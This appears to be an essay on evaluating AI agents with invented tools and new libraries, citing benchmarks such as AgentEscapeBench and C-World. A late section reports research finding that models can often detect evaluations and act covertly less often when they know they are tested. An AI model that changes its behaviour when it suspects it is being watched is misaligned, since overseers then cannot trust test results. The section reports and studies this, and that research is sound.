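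If models rely on old knowledge, they should have the most trouble when a new tool contradicts it. Thimmaiah and colleagues found large drops in performance when a plus sign meant subtraction. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of conflict in real libraries, where the documentation for a changed function contradicts what the model learned in training.

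This explanation can be stretched to fit any success, because a critic can always find a familiar structure afterwards. To make the claim testable, the critic has to name that structure in advance and predict where it will mislead the model.

### The case that reading tool descriptions is a trained skill

A model whose training data didn't include Tholl may still have been trained on thousands of lists of functions, each with a name, a description and parameters, followed by correct calls. Using Tholl would then be a familiar kind of task.

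*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can produce such practice in bulk. This environment builder, also known as ToolGym, offers 5,571 real tools from 204 applications, including Gmail and GitHub, and software that writes long tasks for them. A controller between the agent and the tools can cause timeouts, corrupt results or change the user's requirements partway through a task.

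C-World can also run without the real tools:

1. The researchers sort tools into categories, such as email and calendars, and write a card for each category that describes typical replies and failures.
2. When an agent calls a tool, a language model receives the card, the tool's description and a record of the session.
3. It writes a plausible reply, which the agent receives as the tool's result.

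Since the language model needs only a card and a description, the tool doesn't have to exist. A developer could use this method to train agents on any number of invented tools.

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 1,170 samples of agents choosing and calling tools. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19.93% to 28.58% on BFCL, a widely used test of function calling, and from 4.40% to 15.30% on MCP-Universe, a test with real services. Qwen3-8B improved from 18.32% to 30.05% on BFCL, but only from 6.35% to 8.86% on MCP-Universe. Training on some tools therefore improved performance with others. The paper does not specify whether the samples came from real or simulated tools, so it doesn't show that training on invented tools has this effect.

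It is also unclear how closely the simulation matches the real tools. Xi and colleagues report that the two rank nine models similarly, with a correlation of 0.883 (identical rankings would give 1). That figure matches the correlation obtained by using the ranking after the first round of work with the real tools. The final overall scores in the published tables give a correlation of only 0.60.

A skill learned through practice is still real. Fine-tuning in *NovelAPIBench* also made a model better at using documentation for functions it hadn't trained on, which most users would welcome. But a model with a lot of practice on neat lists of functions may do much worse with a company's badly organised internal notes. Practice with simulated failures can also teach set responses, so an agent that recovers from an invented tool's timeout may be repeating what it learned in training.

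### Chollet's measure: how much help did the model need?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to take practice and prior knowledge into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or enough training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula is:

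**efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)**

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from the simplest solution to its training examples. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system already had, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Chollet defined all three in terms of the length of the shortest program that produces a solution. There is no general way to calculate that length, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what researchers should record than as a way to score models.

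Evaluators who test an agent with an invented tool should record how much documentation, how many examples and how many calls the agent needed, as well as its final score. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had perfect scores in ScrambleToolBench with scrambled names, but Sonnet needed many more actions per task.

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small models on 169 tasks with ndonnx. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 20.36% with no help and 38.05% when given documentation for the functions each task required. The researchers also had the model write about 20,000 practice problems and solutions from the library's documentation, filtered out the bad ones and trained it on the rest. It then solved 48.17% without any documentation in the prompt. Training gave the higher score, but providing the relevant documentation achieved more than half of the same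 improvement with a tiny fraction of the work.

Prior knowledge is the hardest part to measure because developers rarely publish their training data. Testing a model without the documentation gives some idea of what it already knew about the subject, but not of how much practice it has had at reading documentation.

Chollet also distinguished between tasks that are new to a system and tasks that its developer didn't anticipate either. A tool invented last week is new to every model. But a developer who trains models on thousands of simulated tools has anticipated unfamiliar ones, so a pass partly reflects the developer's preparation.

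### AgentEscapeBench: combining tools in an escape room

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could combine tools in ways they hadn't seen before. Each of the 270 tasks is a text-based escape room. To escape, the agent must find the correct output of a final tool, whose inputs depend on other tools and items, some of which are hidden at first. The agent can inspect an object or call a tool, and if a call fails, it learns which inputs were wrong.

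A program builds each room backwards from the final tool, adding tools and items that supply the missing inputs until there are 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 in all. A language model then chooses starting values and writes a story in one of eight styles, such as cyberpunk or detective fiction. Agents may take up to 35 actions in the smallest rooms and up to 200 in the largest.

AgentEscapeBench puts familiar tools into new stories and combinations. The tools perform operations such as unzipping a file, finding the shortest route through a network or calculating a greatest common divisor, and they have descriptive names such as `calc_gcd`. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can combine tools, not whether it can learn how each one works.

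In one ten-part task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a passphrase to unzip a file, found the shortest route through the network described in it, and multiplied the route's length by a checksum. The final tool, the "Mainframe Override Core", raises a number to a power and returns the remainder after a division. Opus had to work out some of the connections, such as which text was the passphrase, but for many other inputs the documentation already named the tool whose output to use.

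The task also had an accidental shortcut. It involved raising a greatest common divisor to a power, but that divisor was 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the remaining steps could not affect the answer.

The table shows the percentage of rooms that people and models escaped from. Each size had 60 rooms, except the largest, which had 30. Each model tried each room once.

| | 5 parts | 10 parts | 15 parts | 20 parts | 25 parts |
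|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 86.7 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 78.3 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 36.7 | not tested |
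| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 | not tested |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 86.7 | 63.3 | 31.7 | 15.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | not tested |
| Kimi K2 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 11.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.3 | 58.3 | 16.7 | not tested | not tested |

Four smaller Qwen models escaped from at most 10% of the 15-part rooms.

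Most agents could handle individual tools but lost track of the whole. In the largest rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 74% of the parts but escaped only 13.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues also examined the agents' calls in rooms with 20 parts:

- **Calling tools too early.** Of the calls that depended on earlier results, Opus 4.6 made 17.1% before it had those results, and Doubao made 45.1%. In the smallest rooms, most models stayed below 9%.
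- **Using the wrong values.** Only about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Opus 4.6's dependent calls used values that came from the right earlier tools. The weaker models fell below 20%.
- **Leaving out inputs.** MiniMax-M2 did this 13.4 times per room on average.
- **Making unnecessary calls.** About 37 calls would have been enough on average. Opus 4.6 made 101 and GPT-5.4 made 214.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task, while people adapt. The scores don't establish this, because a longer task also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing five parts, and its risk of failing is the same at each part, its chance of completing 25 parts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, so the length of the task is enough to explain its decline.

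The same calculation gives 85% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far above their actual scores of 43.3% and 13.3%. Both models evidently had extra difficulty with large rooms. People also scored lower than predicted, at 80% instead of 92%. The number of parts is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, because a room may contain one long chain or several short ones.

The researchers also did not give agents the same chains of tools in a familiar setting, such as an office task, so there is no way to tell how much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar rooms and how much from keeping track of so many values.

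### Do the results carry over to real work?

A company's private code library is probably the nearest real equivalent of an invented tool, since public training data should contain little about it. Researchers rarely have access to private libraries, so they use recent public ones instead. Zhang et al. and Li et al. used the same tasks with ndonnx and numba-cuda, which both first appeared in 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt, with no documentation and with documentation for exactly the functions each task required.

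| Model | Study | ndonnx, none | ndonnx, exact | numba-cuda, none | numba-cuda, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 15.9 | 30.4 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Zhang and colleagues | 27.2 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 24.3 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Li and colleagues | 34.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Without documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 23.4% of the ndonnx tasks in one study and 12.2% in the other, perhaps because the researchers used different settings. All the models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and none could run and correct its code in these comparisons.

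Documentation helped models find the right functions. For three small models that Zhang and colleagues examined, it reduced the share of ndonnx calls to nonexistent functions from 26.3% to 1.6%. But the models' programs still used only about half of the functions that the tasks were supposed to require. Some programs passed by replacing library functions with ordinary code, so their success isn't evidence that the models had learned the library.

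Li and colleagues then had models learn from experience. Their system, MEMCoder, runs each program and saves notes on individual functions, pairs of functions and whole tasks. It adds the relevant notes to later prompts, for example a reminder to convert ordinary values into ndonnx arrays first. The notes raised scores by an average of 18.41 percentage points compared with searching the documentation alone.

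The models used these notes differently. On numba-cuda, LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 45.99% with all the notes but 15.88% without those on whole tasks. The whole-task notes include working solutions to similar problems, and the model was probably copying and adjusting many of them. GLM-4-Plus hardly needed the whole-task notes, scoring 71.12% with them and 68.45% without, but it dropped to 53.48% without the notes on individual functions, which looks more like learning how the library works.

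Larger projects are harder still. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used projects built on recent software frameworks, most of them created since March 2024, and supplied documentation, source code and examples to learn from. Six leading models from 2025 averaged between 6.1% and 8.9% when they wrote the code in one attempt. The best coding agent, Claude Code, reached 34.2%. The most common errors were misusing the frameworks' functions and breaking their rules about data.

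These results suggest that a high score with a small invented tool may not carry over to a large library. None of the three studies also tested its models on an invented tool, so we can't tell how much of the score carries over. A real private library could be harder than these public ones if its documentation is worse, or easier if colleagues have left plenty of working code to imitate.

### Could a model recognise the test?

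Results may also fail to carry over to real use if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Names such as `function_987` and Mainframe Override Core could reveal the test because few people work with anything that has such a name.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly when they knew they were being tested.

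Neither study isolates the effect of an invented tool. We don't know whether meaningless names or unlikely stories make models more suspicious, or whether that would raise or lower their scores. Suspicion might well matter in tests with faulty tools, because Gemini 3.1 Pro handled far more silent faults in ToolMaze when the prompt warned it about them. A model that recognised the test might behave as though it had received that warning. Researchers could check by setting the same tool, with the same faults, in an escape-room story and in an ordinary office.

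### Comparisons that would settle more

Researchers can test the three explanations by giving agents the original and altered versions of Tholl. Agents that succeed only with the original are probably relying on what they already knew about rotating lists.

Researchers could also vary the form of the manual to find out how much success depends on practice with tool descriptions. One agent would get the usual list of functions and parameters, and another would get the same facts in a long email from a colleague. If the email lowered scores on both versions of Tholl, the agents' skill would depend partly on the familiar format.

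Near and far tasks, such as fetching and moving a record in Tholl, would help distinguish copying from understanding. Researchers should count an agent's calls as well as its correct answers, then give the agent another far task with the same tool. An agent that had learned how the tool works should need fewer calls the second time.

The most informative comparison would change a rule midway through the test. Tholl would work as its manual describes for ten tasks, and then `lift` would start to reverse the direction of `turn`. Some agents would get a note about the change, and others would have to discover it from the results. An agent that read the note but kept using the old rule would be relying too much on what it had already learned. If agents adapted only when they got the note, they would be good at using documentation but poor at learning from the tool's behavior.

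ScrambleToolBench changes function names midway, and the best agents recovered, though they searched inefficiently. Changing what a function does would be a harder test, because the agent couldn't recover just by finding the old function under another name. Researchers would also need a different change for each new test, since a published one could soon enter the training data.
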